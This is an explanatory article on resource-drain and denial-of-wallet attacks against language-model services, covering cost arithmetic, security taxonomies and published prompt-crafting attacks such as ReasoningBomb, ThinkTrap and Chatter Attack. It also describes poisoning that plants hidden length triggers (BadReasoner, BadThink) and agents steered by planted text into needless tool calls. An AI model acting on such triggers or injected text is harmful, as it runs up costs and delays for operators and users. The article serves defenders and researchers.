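# Resource-drain attacks on AI services: how costly computation is triggered on purpose, and what it does to availability, budgets and public trust

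## What a resource-drain attack is and who pays for it

A resource-drain attack is the deliberate use of an AI service to waste computation or money. The usual target is a service built on a large language model, a program that reads text and continues it. Such services include customer-support chatbots, coding assistants and the paid interfaces that connect other companies' software to a model. Large models run on specialised processors, which are expensive and in limited supply. A request that occupies them for minutes instead of seconds does harm even if the answer is ordinary. Other users have to wait, and with enough such requests the service stops responding. If the operator pays by usage, the service may also keep running normally, and the harm is a larger bill later.

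The attacker sends requests that the service accepts by design, so there is no need to break into anything. Each request, taken alone, can look like one from a demanding customer. The attack is a form of denial of service, the family of attacks that keep legitimate users from a system. Its closest relative is more than twenty years old and does not involve AI.

### Worst cases on purpose

Many algorithms run fast on typical input and slowly on rare input, which programmers accept because the rare input almost never occurs. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that an attacker can cause a denial of service by supplying the rare input on purpose. Their main example was the hash table, which stores items in numbered buckets and uses a formula to choose each item's bucket. The formula normally spreads items widely, so the program can find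 any one of them almost at once. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program has to check all the earlier items each time it adds another, so adding *n* items takes work proportional to *n*² instead of *n*. This almost never happens by chance, but an attacker who knows the formula can compute items that all land in one bucket.

Crosby and Wallach spent about an hour of processor time computing such strings for two versions of the Perl programming language. They then loaded some 90,000 of them, roughly two megabytes of text, into a Perl table. Strings aimed at the version in use took 6,506 seconds to load, almost two hours, while strings aimed at the other version took under two seconds. Doubling the number of strings would have quadrupled the work. The strings only had to be computed once, since the same ones work against any program that uses the same formula.

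Flooding, the more familiar kind of denial of service, sends a target more traffic than it can handle. Another of their experiments compares flooding with crafted packets on one machine. Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intrusions, could process about 1,200 connection-opening packets a second on their test server, or 400 kilobits a second, and any faster stream would have overloaded it. Packets chosen to collide in one of Bro's tables cut its capacity to 24 a second. A stream of only 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, then made it drop 71% of its traffic. The crafted stream therefore needed about a twenty-fifth of the bandwidth of a flood. The gain can be much smaller against other programs. Crafted addresses sent to the Squid web cache lengthened a loading job from 10.55 minutes to 14.57, a slowdown that most operators would tolerate.

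They described two kinds of remedy. A program can pick its formula at random from a suitable family each time it starts, so that outsiders cannot predict which items will collide. It can also limit the size of its input. The Apache web server had a step whose work grew with the square of the number of header fields in a request, and its developers made the step harmless by accepting at most 100 fields.

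Only the cap carries over easily to language models. A hash table's slow path is a flaw that no honest user needs, but a language model also takes its slow path for hard questions and long documents, so an operator cannot remove it without removing part of the service. Crosby and Wallach thought that making a client solve a computing puzzle before the server does any work might make sense for operations that inherently need a lot of computation, such as certain steps in encryption, but not where a badly chosen algorithm caused the load. Long answers from a language model inherently need a lot of computation, which is why much of the defence against resource-drain attacks relies on limits and on who has to pay before the work starts.

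*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks of this type on AI systems as the same idea applied to neural networks. They exhaust model computation by making each request cause extra work. A single well-formed input of ordinary size can pass filters that count requests or measure their length. The older defences sit at the edge of the network, where they can't detect how much work a request will cause.

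### From prompt to bill

A language model handles text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and most services bill by the token. When a request arrives, the serving software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model processes them largely in parallel. The model then writes its output one token at a time, adding each to the text so far and running again to produce the next. It stops when it produces an end-of-sequence token or when the software cuts it off at a limit.

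A model uses less computation per token to read a prompt than to write an answer, because each written token needs its own pass through the model. The length of the prompt is fixed on arrival, but nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be. That depends on what the model does with the prompt, which an attacker can write so as to influence the length. Many current models also produce reasoning tokens while working towards an answer, and someone pays for these even when the user never sees them. Gu and colleagues cite a report of one harmless-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

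Gu and colleagues point out that the computation needed to write a response grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens written. This is slower than the *n*² growth in Crosby and Wallach's hash-table examples. The attacker's leverage therefore comes entirely from raising the number of tokens, and the damage from any one request is limited by the maximum number the service lets the model write.

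The price of a request follows directly:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + ((visible output tokens + reasoning tokens) × output price) + charges for tool calls

A tool call is an action that the model triggers in other software, such as a web search. Its result usually goes back to the model as further input, so the call adds to the first term as well as the last.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, a service charges $1 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An ordinary request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.001 plus $0.005, or $0.006. If something in the prompt makes the model produce 19,000 output tokens instead, the request costs $0.001 plus $0.19, or $0.191. The table compares these requests with two variations.

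| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens, visible and reasoning | Cost | Multiple of the ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 500 | $0.006 | 1 |
| Inflated output | 1,000 | 19,000 | $0.191 | about 32 |
| Inflated output, service stops at 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | $0.021 | 3.5 |
| Inflated input | 20,000 | 500 | $0.025 | about 4 |

At these prices, padding the input by 19,000 tokens raises the bill far less than adding 18,500 tokens to the output. It is also easier to spot, because the attacker has to send all that text, whereas a short request can trigger a long output. If 18,900 of the 19,000 output tokens are reasoning and only 100 are visible, the bill is still $0.191, but the user sees a short and possibly correct reply. A monitor that checks only the quality of answers would miss the attack. Tool calls can matter just as much. Ten searches at an assumed one cent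 each add $0.10, nearly seventeen times the cost of the ordinary request.

The last column of the table gives the amplification factor, which is the token use or price of the attacked request divided by that of an ordinary request of the same kind. The factor depends heavily on which measure is used. The inflated request in the example has 38 times the output tokens of the ordinary one, about 13 times the total tokens and about 32 times the price, and all three are valid amplification factors. The choice of ordinary request matters even more. If the ordinary answer on some service were 50 tokens long, the price ratio for the same inflated request would be 127, and if it were 2,000 tokens long, about 9.

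For this reason, Gu and colleagues define the factor against the median of a set of harmless requests run with the same model, settings, hardware and type of task as the attack. They also recommend that researchers fix the set without reference to the quantity under attack. They warn that a very large ratio may only reflect a tiny baseline, and that more tokens need not mean proportionally more delay, because memory traffic and how a server groups requests also affect speed. An operator who reads of a "50-times" attack needs to know what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

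Even a well-measured factor covers only the victim's side. The cost asymmetry is what the victim pays for a request divided by what the attacker pays to send it. Ordinary software has the same problem, which MITRE, a non-profit that maintains standard catalogues in computer security, lists as CWE-405, Asymmetric Resource Consumption. A product with this weakness lets an adversary use up excessive resources without doing equivalent work or proving authorisation.

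To measure the asymmetry between the attacker's costs and the victim's, Gu and colleagues recommend separating the attacker's one-time development cost from the cost of each attempt, counting failed attempts, and expressing both sides in the same unit, such as money. They observe that most published studies report only the victim's costs.

In a hypothetical campaign, an attacker spends $100 on preparation and then sends 10,000 requests to a free public service at a tenth of a cent each, for a total of $110. A quarter of the requests work and cost the victim $0.191 each, while the rest cost the usual $0.006. The victim pays $522.50, so the asymmetry, the victim's cost divided by the attacker's, is just under 5. That is far below the 191 for a single successful request when preparation is left out. With 100,000 requests, the preparation cost is spread more thinly and the asymmetry rises to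 about 26. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of requests, which is one reason why limiting the total that any one source can consume does more than searching for clever prompts.

### Who ends up with the bill

The request in the example costs $0.191 no matter who sends it, but whether anyone would send it a thousand times depends on who pays.

| Where the attacker sends 1,000 inflated requests | What the attacker pays | Who bears the $191 | What bounds the loss |
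|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own pay-per-token account | $191 | The attacker | The attacker's budget |
| A free tier | Close to nothing | The provider | The free allowance, times the number of accounts |
| A flat monthly subscription | The fee | The provider, above the fee | The plan's usage limit |
| A company's public chatbot that runs on another firm's model | Close to nothing | The company | Whatever limits the company has set |
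| Someone else's account, through a stolen key | The price of the key, if any | The key's owner | The spending limit on the account |

An attacker using a pay-per-token account buys computation at the provider's own price, and if that price covers the provider's costs, the provider makes money on the attack. A thousand dollars buys a little over 5,200 inflated requests. The victim's losses cannot run far ahead of the attacker's, because the attacker's payment covers the work. Security researchers have tried to build a similar limit into services that charge nothing. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues, 2022) studies defences in which every client must verifiably spend some resource, such as computing power, before the server responds. Its algorithms keep the combined cost to the server and its honest clients within a bound that depends on what the attacker spends.

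Charging for use protects a provider only partly. The protection weakens when the price leaves out part of the work, for instance when a provider runs extra checks on a request without charging for them, and it fails if the customer uses the service on credit and never pays. It also does not stop an attacker who is willing to lose money. Gu and colleagues make this point about safety-critical systems, where someone might spend a great deal to delay a single action of one vehicle. A rival with a budget could do the same on a competitor's busiest day. The price limits how long such an attack can last, but other users still have to wait in the queue during it.

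On a free tier, an attacker needs time and accounts rather than money. Assume that a provider allows 20 free requests a day. An ordinary user who makes all 20 requests costs the provider 12 cents a day, while an attacker who sends 20 inflated requests costs it $3.82. A thousand accounts used this way would cost $3,820 a day, so the provider's exposure depends on how hard it is to open many accounts.

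Flat subscriptions sit in between. At the assumed token prices, a $20 plan pays for about 3,300 ordinary requests a month but only about 105 inflated ones. Any further requests that month cost the provider money but add nothing to the subscriber's bill. Some subscribers reach that point with no ill intent, by giving a reasoning model difficult work all day. An attack differs only in its purpose, which token counts don't show, so a usage limit has to treat enthusiasts and attackers alike.

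Public chatbots should worry most readers who run a service, because the company that can stop an attack most directly is often small, has no security staff, and pays for the attacker's use. A retailer, for example, puts an assistant on its website and pays a model provider for every token, while visitors use it for free. An attacker who poses as a visitor runs up the retailer's bill. The provider still charges for that use, since it did what the retailer's software requested.

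Limiting the number of requests helps less than it seems to, because even ten requests a minute add up to 14,400 a day. Those cost $86 if they are ordinary and $2,750 if they are inflated. The chatbot may still answer other visitors normally, since the provider has a large capacity and the retailer uses only a small share of it. An attack that aims to increase the victim's bill, whether or not the service stays up, is called a denial-of-wallet attack.

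An operator that runs a model on its own machines has no token bill, so the same attack causes delay instead. If the number of machines is fixed, the extra work queues up and everyone waits. If the operator automatically rents more machines when load rises, users may notice little, but the rental bill grows. Choosing between fixed and automatic capacity is therefore partly a choice between slower service and higher bills during an attack.

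Stolen keys, the last case in the table, differ from the others because the person using the key usually wants the model's output. This makes no practical difference to the key's owner, who is still charged for work that somebody else ordered.

A paying customer can also be the victim. AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools and reading the results, take in web pages and documents that other people wrote. If one of these contains text that sends the agent into pointless work, the customer is billed for it, and the attacker never contacts the service. The price per token deters an attacker who uses a personal account, but here it helps the attacker by adding to the customer's bill.

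### The official names

Anyone who has to report these attacks or check a supplier's claims about them will find them under several headings that only partly overlap. Researchers use additional names. Gu and colleagues use "latency attack" as the umbrella term and note that others write of sponge, slowdown or energy-latency attacks, while Zhang's 2026 paper is titled *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*.

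The category that practitioners cite most often is *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from the 2025 list of ten risks for language-model applications published by OWASP, a community organisation for software security. It describes applications that let users run the model excessively and without control. The entry covers overload and denial of wallet, but also theft, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to copy it. It is therefore wider than resource drain, and a supplier who claims to have dealt with it may have worked mainly on preventing theft.

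OWASP (2026) replaced the 2025 edition on 3 August 2026, and Unbounded Consumption is now sixth, with the code LLM06:2026. A code given without its year is ambiguous, as the side-by-side ranking in Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) shows. In 2025, LLM06 stood for Excessive Agency, the risk from AI systems with more power to act than they need, and in 2026, LLM10 stands for Improper Output Handling.

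According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new entry also shifts its emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry and warns of "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost" to the attacker. Invicti and Citadelo, which both sell security services, agree that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough on its own.

The climb from tenth to sixth is weaker evidence than it looks that such attacks have become common. OWASP checked its list against real incidents for the first time, using 7,714 from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. But the incidents carry only a quarter of the weight in the ranking and a vote among practitioners carries the rest, so sixth place mostly reflects how worried practitioners are, and that worry may well be justified. Public vulnerability databases are also a poor source of data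 on unexpected bills, because a company can pay one without reporting a flaw.

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, sorts them by the attacker's goal. *Denial of AI Service* (AML.T0029) covers attacks meant to degrade a service or shut it down, whether by a flood of requests or by inputs that demand heavy and useless computation. *Cost Harvesting* (AML.T0034) covers attacks meant to raise the victim's costs, and corresponds to denial-of-wallet. MITRE separates it from resource hijacking, in which the attacker takes over computing power for private use, and considers it especially relevant to cloud services that charge by usage. The same request can fall under both Denial of AI Service and Cost Harvesting, because an attack meant to raise costs may also fill queues and slow the service for everyone. An investigator who has only the server logs often cannot tell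 which harm the attacker intended.

Cost Harvesting has three sub-techniques, which differ in how the attacker creates the expense:

- MITRE's *Excessive Queries* covers large numbers of otherwise normal requests, which exploit automatic scaling and usage-based billing. The amplification factor here is about 1, and the harm comes from volume.
- MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* covers a smaller number of requests that are each costly, through long inputs, very long outputs or complex reasoning, and also "sponge examples", inputs that researchers build to maximise a model's energy use or delay. MITRE notes that these may be harder to detect and block than a flood.
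- MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* covers agents that an attacker tricks into needless tool calls, or into loops in which the agent keeps handing itself more work.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, has the narrowest fit. It defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system. This category includes energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014), which require only the ability to query the model. But the taxonomy lists these attacks under predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. Its index for generative AI, which includes language models, has no energy-latency entry. The availability violations listed there are data poisoning, prompt injection and indirect prompt injection, which describe how an attack gets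 in without specifying what it uses up.

NIST's definition also requires that access be disrupted. If an attack runs up a bill of thousands of dollars for a chatbot's owner but the chatbot keeps running smoothly, nobody loses access, so the attack falls outside the definition. A company that built its list of threats from the NIST categories alone could miss these denial-of-wallet attacks. MITRE's Cost Harvesting and OWASP's Unbounded Consumption both include them, by name or by description.

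## Finding out which requests cost the most

Even without testing, an operator can work out the most that one reply can cost. If the serving software stops every reply at 32,000 tokens and output costs $10 per million tokens, a reply costs at most 32 cents, plus the price of reading the prompt and of any tool calls. A limit like this is a hard cap, meaning the software enforces it whatever the model or the user does. Testing shows how close requests can get to the cap, how often they get there and how much skill that takes.

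Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum established by proof or exhaustive checking. Most studies report only the most computationally demanding inputs the researchers found. Their results are therefore lower bounds on the true maximum, and a better search may find a higher value.

A useful test takes a fixed set of ordinary requests from the service's own traffic and runs each one several times alongside the requests suspected of being expensive. The repeats are needed because language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce replies of very different lengths. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran every prompt three times on ten models. Replies to their own attack prompts averaged 18,759 tokens, and half the gap between the longest and shortest reply averaged about 3,000 tokens. For one older attack on one of the models,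 half the gap was 88% of the mean.

For each run, the tester needs the number of input, visible output and reasoning tokens, the time taken, any tool calls, and whether the reply ended by itself or hit the cap. Averages alone can mislead because a few prompts may cause most of the longest replies. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small group of prompts accounted for most of the replies that hit the cap.

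Stress tests should be run on machines that the tester controls. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the stress tests for *ThinkTrap* on private and university servers with the administrators' permission, and sent commercial services only limited trial queries within the published usage rules.

Unusually short reasoning is also worth logging. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, which OpenAI published in January 2025, describes a "Think Less" attack, in which a prompt gets a reasoning model to use less computation than it otherwise would. Reasoning models tend to resist manipulation less well when they use less computation. According to the paper, a defender can observe the attack because the amount of computation is abnormally small. Lowering the cap on reasoning may therefore save money but also make the model easier to manipulate.

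### Expensive requests that need no skill

Anyone can make a model do a lot of work by requesting a long output, such as a translated manual or 500 product descriptions. The computation needed is easy to estimate by multiplying the number of items by the tokens per item. These requests look like ordinary use, and most of them are.

Telling a model to repeat itself or never to stop is a less reliable way to get a long reply. Manu and colleagues measure replies with an over-generation factor, the length of the reply divided by the model's context window (the amount of text the model can nominally handle at once). On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with a window of about 4,000 tokens, replies to requests for endless text averaged 0.96 windows. Replies averaged 0.54 windows for requests to repeat, count or write at length, and 0.27 for ordinary instructions. Only 0.5% of replies to the endless-text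 requests reached the limit of four windows.

Hard problems work better on reasoning models. Liu and colleagues compared their crafted prompts with requests of increasing difficulty, so their study is the most useful test of whether crafting matters. The table gives the average reply length in tokens for five of the ten models and for all ten together.

| Request | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Average of ten |
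|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 48 | 791 | 401 | 1,232 | 781 | 1,158 |
| Trick questions about everyday situations (SimpleBench) | 653 | 6,407 | 4,253 | 1,505 | 2,411 | 4,267 |
| School competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 3,325 | 18,136 | 9,591 | 2,222 | 11,534 | 11,926 |
| Puzzles that a language model wrote on request | 2,303 | 15,721 | 20,465 | 6,400 | 15,949 | 13,904 |
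| ReasoningBomb's crafted puzzles | 2,688 | 21,538 | 24,701 | 6,783 | 21,646 | 18,759 |

Model-written puzzles produce responses 12 times as long on average as factual questions do, and creating them requires only access to a language model. ReasoningBomb's specialised training adds another 35% on average, but only 6% on GPT-5. On Kimi-K2, the one model in the table that doesn't write out a separate chain of reasoning, plain competition problems cost more than ReasoningBomb's puzzles. At $10 per million output tokens, an average factual question costs about 1 cent, a model-written puzzle 14 cents and a ReasoningBomb puzzle 19 cents.

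Problems that lack a necessary fact are another easy way to trigger long replies. A reasoning model often keeps rereading the question and trying new interpretations instead of reporting that the problem has no answer. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models on school mathematics problems, both intact and with a premise missing. Removing the premise increased the average reply from 343 tokens to 3,093 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 367 to 1,038 for OpenAI's o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell from 530 to 409, although its replies to harder competition problems nearly tripled in length when a premise was missing. Honest users often leave out facts too, so an operator should expect some of this cost even without an attacker.

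### Sponge examples and the end-of-sequence token

Research on crafted inputs began with hardware. Many of the simple units in a neural network output zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces that saving. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called such inputs sponge examples. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) summarises their main results. Energy use and delay rose roughly 30-fold on language-processing models whose internals the researchers could inspect. They also slowed Microsoft Azure's translation service from about 1 millisecond to about 6 seconds, with access only to its public interface. That is a 6,000-fold slowdown, but the ratio is so high largely because the starting time was so short.

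In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) studied how images with uniform surfaces affect the number of zeros in a neural network's activations. They then used this to design simpler attack images that were as effective as optimised sponge images and took a fraction of the computing time to create.

Much of this doesn't carry over to current language models. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip zeros, as Gu and colleagues note, so attackers have no such saving to remove. Li and colleagues add that some sponge techniques relied on a two-part design common in older translation systems, which most current language models lack. Attackers could still target the length of the reply and the end-of-sequence token that ends it.

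At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including the end-of-sequence token. Suppose, as a simplification, that this token has the same probability *p* at every step. With a hard cap of *B* tokens, the average length of a reply is

average length = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*B*) / *p*

which is close to 1/*p* when the cap is far away. A stopping probability of 0.2% gives replies of about 500 tokens. Lowering it to 0.01% gives about 10,000 without a cap, and about 1,800 with a cap of 2,000. Real stopping probabilities vary, being tiny in the middle of a sentence and high after a complete answer, but the principle holds: a small shift in a small probability can change the length enormously, and the cap limits the effect.

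Early attacks of this kind made tiny changes to sentences submitted to translation models, which kept the models generating text until the output neared its maximum length. For chatbots, the best-known example is the Engorgio prompt, which Jianshuo Dong and colleagues published in 2024. They use the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, to compute which changes to a prompt make the model less likely to stop. Someone who can only send text to a commercial service cannot do that calculation.

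Engorgio has performed poorly in later comparisons. Liu and colleagues sent Engorgio prompts to their ten models and got average replies of 282 to 731 tokens, shorter than the replies to factual questions. The test was hard because they had no access to the models' weights. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, classed Engorgio as an attack that does use the weights and still found only modest gains on school mathematics, from 1.3 times the ordinary length on one model to 3.4 times on another. They attribute this to the length of the target, since an attack that tries to control thousands of future steps can fail when a single unexpected token sends the reply in another direction.

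### Longer replies through training data

Attackers can also change the model itself. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) applied the idea behind sponge examples to training instead of inputs. An attacker who controls a few training updates, for instance because the owner has outsourced training, can make the finished model slower and increase its energy use on every input. In their experiments, this almost cancelled the benefit of the specialised chips. They judged that repairing a poisoned model might cost more than most users could afford.

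The equivalent target in a language model is its tendency to stop generating text. A model learns where to stop from training texts that end with the end-of-sequence token, so examples without that token teach it to continue. Manu and colleagues describe an attack called P-DoS that works this way. It assumes the attacker controls the data used for fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task. A company can cause the same fault by accident if its software drops the token while preparing the data.

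Two further attacks, BadReasoner and BadThink, plant a hidden trigger, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The model reasons at normal length until the trigger appears in a prompt. Running the same ordinary requests before and after each round of fine-tuning would reveal a general increase in length or in the share of replies that hit the cap, but it would probably miss a trigger, since ordinary requests are unlikely to contain it. The safeguards against triggers are control over who supplies the training data and a hard cap.

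### Prompts that keep a model reasoning

Recent attacks mostly target reasoning models, which normally give long replies, and attackers don't have to directly prevent these models from ending a reply. Searching for prompts that trigger long replies gets slower as it succeeds, because whoever is searching has to wait for each reply. In a test by Liu and colleagues, seven prompts of increasing strength took from 23 to 191 seconds each on a server with eight graphics processors.

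ReasoningBomb avoids the wait by estimating how long a model will reason. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to make this estimate in about 0.2 milliseconds, using the model's internal state just after it has read the prompt. They then trained another model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles with high estimates. The estimates are rough, and the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.56 on a model the network had not seen. Comparing the estimates for two replies identified the longer one about 71% of the time, which was enough for training.

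The paper's "6–7×" figure compares the crafted prompts' average output of 18,759 tokens with an average of about 2,700 for the factual and trick questions combined. The crafted prompts produce 16 times as many tokens as the factual questions alone and 4.4 times as many as the trick questions. The paper also gives a ratio of output to input tokens of 286.7, but unmodified competition problems already reach 97 on that measure. The 286.7 ratio comes from a version of the attack with shorter prompts and replies, while the version that averages 18,759 tokens has a ratio of 104.

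Wang and colleagues used only the model's text replies. They split mathematics problems into premises and a question, then used a genetic algorithm to repeatedly recombine parts of different problems, favouring those that drew long replies with many signs of hesitation. The resulting problems look like mathematics but are incoherent. On DeepSeek-R1, the longest reply to a competition problem rose from 467 tokens to 12,206, the 26.1-fold increase that the paper headlines.

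That ratio is high largely because the baseline reply was short. Qwen3 wrote the longest reply in the same comparison, at 22,303 tokens, but its factor is only 2.5 because it wrote 9,016 tokens on an ordinary problem. The paper's summary also compares the 26.1 with a factor of 3.2 for problems with a missing premise. But on the same model and competition problems that gave the 26.1, missing premises alone produced a reply of 6,769 tokens, a factor of 14.5.

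ThinkTrap also needs only the model's replies. Li and colleagues search over a short list of numbers, convert each list into a 20-token prompt, and use the length of the reply to guide the next attempt. They tested eight models through a public interface, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and one listed as GPT-o4. Replies from four models reached the experiment's limit of 4,096 tokens after a search that used about 10,000 tokens, and replies from the others reached it within 100,000. At the prices of the time, the search cost 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1, 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 cents for GPT-o4.

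The low cost of the search is the strongest part of this result. The 4,096-token limit makes the lengths harder to interpret, because Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6,407 tokens on trick questions not designed as an attack. Li and colleagues compared their prompts with simple, open-ended questions about subjects such as economics and biology, which may be easier to beat than competition mathematics. Still, ten of the prompts a minute eventually exhausted the memory of Li and colleagues' own small server.

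Chatter Attack addresses the weakness that Miao and colleagues saw in end-of-sequence attacks. It searches for a prefix that makes the model begin with a short expression of doubt and keeps the model's attention on that phrase later, rather than trying to control the whole reply. On school mathematics, the average reply of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model grew 31.5-fold, from 424 tokens to 13,346. Replies grew 3.3-fold on QwQ-32b and 7.8-fold on gpt-oss-20b. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 99% to 70%, mainly because many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer. An operator who tracks unfinished replies would have a good chance of noticing the attack.

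Miao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the average reply length, similar to the formula above. The proof assumes that the stopping probability stays below a certain ceiling throughout the reply. It therefore explains why the method can work, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

### Overthinking and loops

Two replies of 20,000 tokens can have different causes and call for different remedies. Zhang and colleagues separate overthinking from what they call unbounded drift. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and can still stop normally, but writes far more than is useful. In unbounded drift, the reply no longer follows the task, or the normal stopping process has broken down, and the text often ends up in a loop. Length alone doesn't distinguish the two, and a reply can begin as overthinking and turn into drift.

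The ReasoningBomb puzzles and the scrambled mathematics of Wang and colleagues mostly cause overthinking. Wang and colleagues found self-contradiction and repeated re-evaluation in the long replies, rather than mere repetition. Engorgio falls under drift. ThinkTrap is harder to classify, because Zhang and colleagues list it under overthinking, while Li and colleagues describe infinite generation loops that repeat the same meaning in moderately varied wording.

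A tester can get a first indication of whether a reply is looping or overthinking by finding where its last new sequence of words ends. Manu and colleagues use sequences of eight tokens and count everything after the last new one as a repetitive tail. A long tail indicates a loop, which the operator can cut short without losing anything useful. Overthinking leaves no such tail, and cutting it short may remove the answer to a hard question. A loop that varies its wording would be misclassified as overthinking.

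Researchers understand loops better than overthinking, though their explanation is still incomplete. Work reviewed by Zhang and colleagues found that once a model begins to repeat itself, each repetition quickly raises the probability of another. Other studies trace part of the mechanism to units in the middle layers that respond to repeated patterns, and to later layers that strengthen the tendency to copy earlier text. This copying is useful in ordinary writing, for instance when a model has to reuse a name, but it leads to loops when nothing else in the network strongly favours a new continuation or a stop.

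Uncertainty also seems to matter. On one account, a model repeats itself when it has no plausible continuation, because earlier text is a safe guess. Training may contribute, because the standard objective rewards predicting the next token and does little to penalise loops over a long reply. Li and colleagues report that their attack works across the range of randomness settings they tried. They think the model repeats patterns when there is little randomness, whereas with more, the end-of-sequence token no longer dominates at the end of a sentence, so replies grow longer and more chaotic.

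The evidence on what causes overthinking is mostly indirect. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, encourages repeated checking even when the question is simple. Miao and colleagues measured uncertainty during reasoning and found that it normally falls as the model approaches an answer. This fits the long replies to problems with missing premises, where there is no answer to approach, and the success of attacks that introduce doubt, but neither observation proves the cause.

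### How much crafting adds, and where it works

An operator deciding which attacks to test for needs to know what an attacker must have, and how much longer the replies to a crafted prompt are than the replies to a request anyone could write. The last column of the table gives the average reply length for the crafted prompt divided by the average for the simple request that drew the longest replies in the same study.

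| Attack and study | What the attacker needs | Commercial models in the main tests | Gain over a simple request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb, Liu and colleagues | Weights of one open model during training, then text access | Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 | 1.35 on average over ten models |
| Scrambled problems, Wang and colleagues | Text replies, about 60 queries per model | o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 to 5.4 over missing premises, median 1.7 |
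| ThinkTrap, Li and colleagues | Text replies | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o4, Magistral | Longer on nearly all models, with replies cut at 4,096 tokens |
| Evolved short prompts, Manu and colleagues | Text replies and the model's token vocabulary | None | 0.98 to 1.45 |
| Chatter Attack, Miao and colleagues | Weights, or token probabilities | None in the main comparison | 1.3, 1.9 and 15 on three open models |

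The entry of 0.98 belongs to a DeepSeek coding model, on which three to seven random words produced replies as long as those from the evolved prompts. Manu and colleagues write that their search beat every baseline on all the models, but it did so clearly only on Phi-3. The other two models in that test are base models, not trained to answer a request and then stop, so almost any fragment of text can make them keep writing. A second attack in the same study learned to write its prompts by reinforcement learning and reached 2.7 windows on Phi-3, against 0.66 for the same setting without an attack prefix. That comparison doesn't include a plain request for endless text.

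Miao and colleagues' 15-fold gain is the exception, and it comes from a small model whose weights the attacker had. Their other version, which they call black-box, reached 18.5 times the ordinary length on that model, but by their formulas it still needs the probabilities the model assigns to particular tokens. Li and colleagues point out that popular commercial interfaces typically don't return these probabilities. Miao and colleagues also report that the attack is less effective on conversational models that don't write out their reasoning.

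The firmest results on commercial services come from Liu, Wang and Li and their colleagues, who show that an attacker with no access to a model's internals can use short prompts to get long replies from several providers' models. Their results give less support to the idea that such attacks need a sophisticated search. In the test by Liu and colleagues, AutoDoS, an older method that relies on very long prompts, drew 32,285 tokens from Claude 4.5, more than ReasoningBomb's 24,701. On GPT-5, a method that plants decoy problems in the material a model reads produced 11,301 tokens, against 9,746 for the best version of ReasoningBomb. These two methods need more input than ReasoningBomb, about 5,200 and 1,400 tokens respectively, which makes them easier to spot. All these commercial models date from 2025, so operators should repeat the measurements on the models they use now.

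Prompts also differ in how well they transfer from one model to another. Readable problems transfer fairly well. Wang and colleagues developed theirs on a small open model, Qwen3-14B, and sent them unchanged to four larger ones, where the average length of replies to simple arithmetic problems grew between 2.3 and 8.1 times. ThinkTrap's prompts, which Li and colleagues tuned to a single model, transferred poorly. Prompts built for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models and, in most cases, on unrelated ones.

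The prompts kept much of their effect on models further trained on the same DeepSeek data, even when the underlying model was different. Li and colleagues conclude that this later training probably introduces the weakness. A company that runs an open model should therefore test it with prompts built for other models trained on the same data, as well as with prompts built for its own. An attacker can download the same weights and prepare an attack without sending the company any requests.

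## Guarding the costly steps that follow a failure

A request can also become expensive after the first model has processed it. Many services answer easy cases with a cheap model and pass the others to a fallback, a slower or more expensive step that begins when the first model fails, abstains or has low confidence. The fallback may be a larger model, another attempt, a second check or a human reviewer. This saves money as long as few requests need the fallback, and an attacker can remove the saving by sending only requests that trigger it.

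Finding a request that triggers the fallback takes patience rather than skill. If 1% of ordinary requests trigger it, an attacker will find one after about 100 attempts on average. The attacker can then resend that request, and if the system handles it the same way, every copy will use the extra computation. Altered copies will often do so too, because a small change to a photo or a sentence tends to leave the model's confidence about as low as before.

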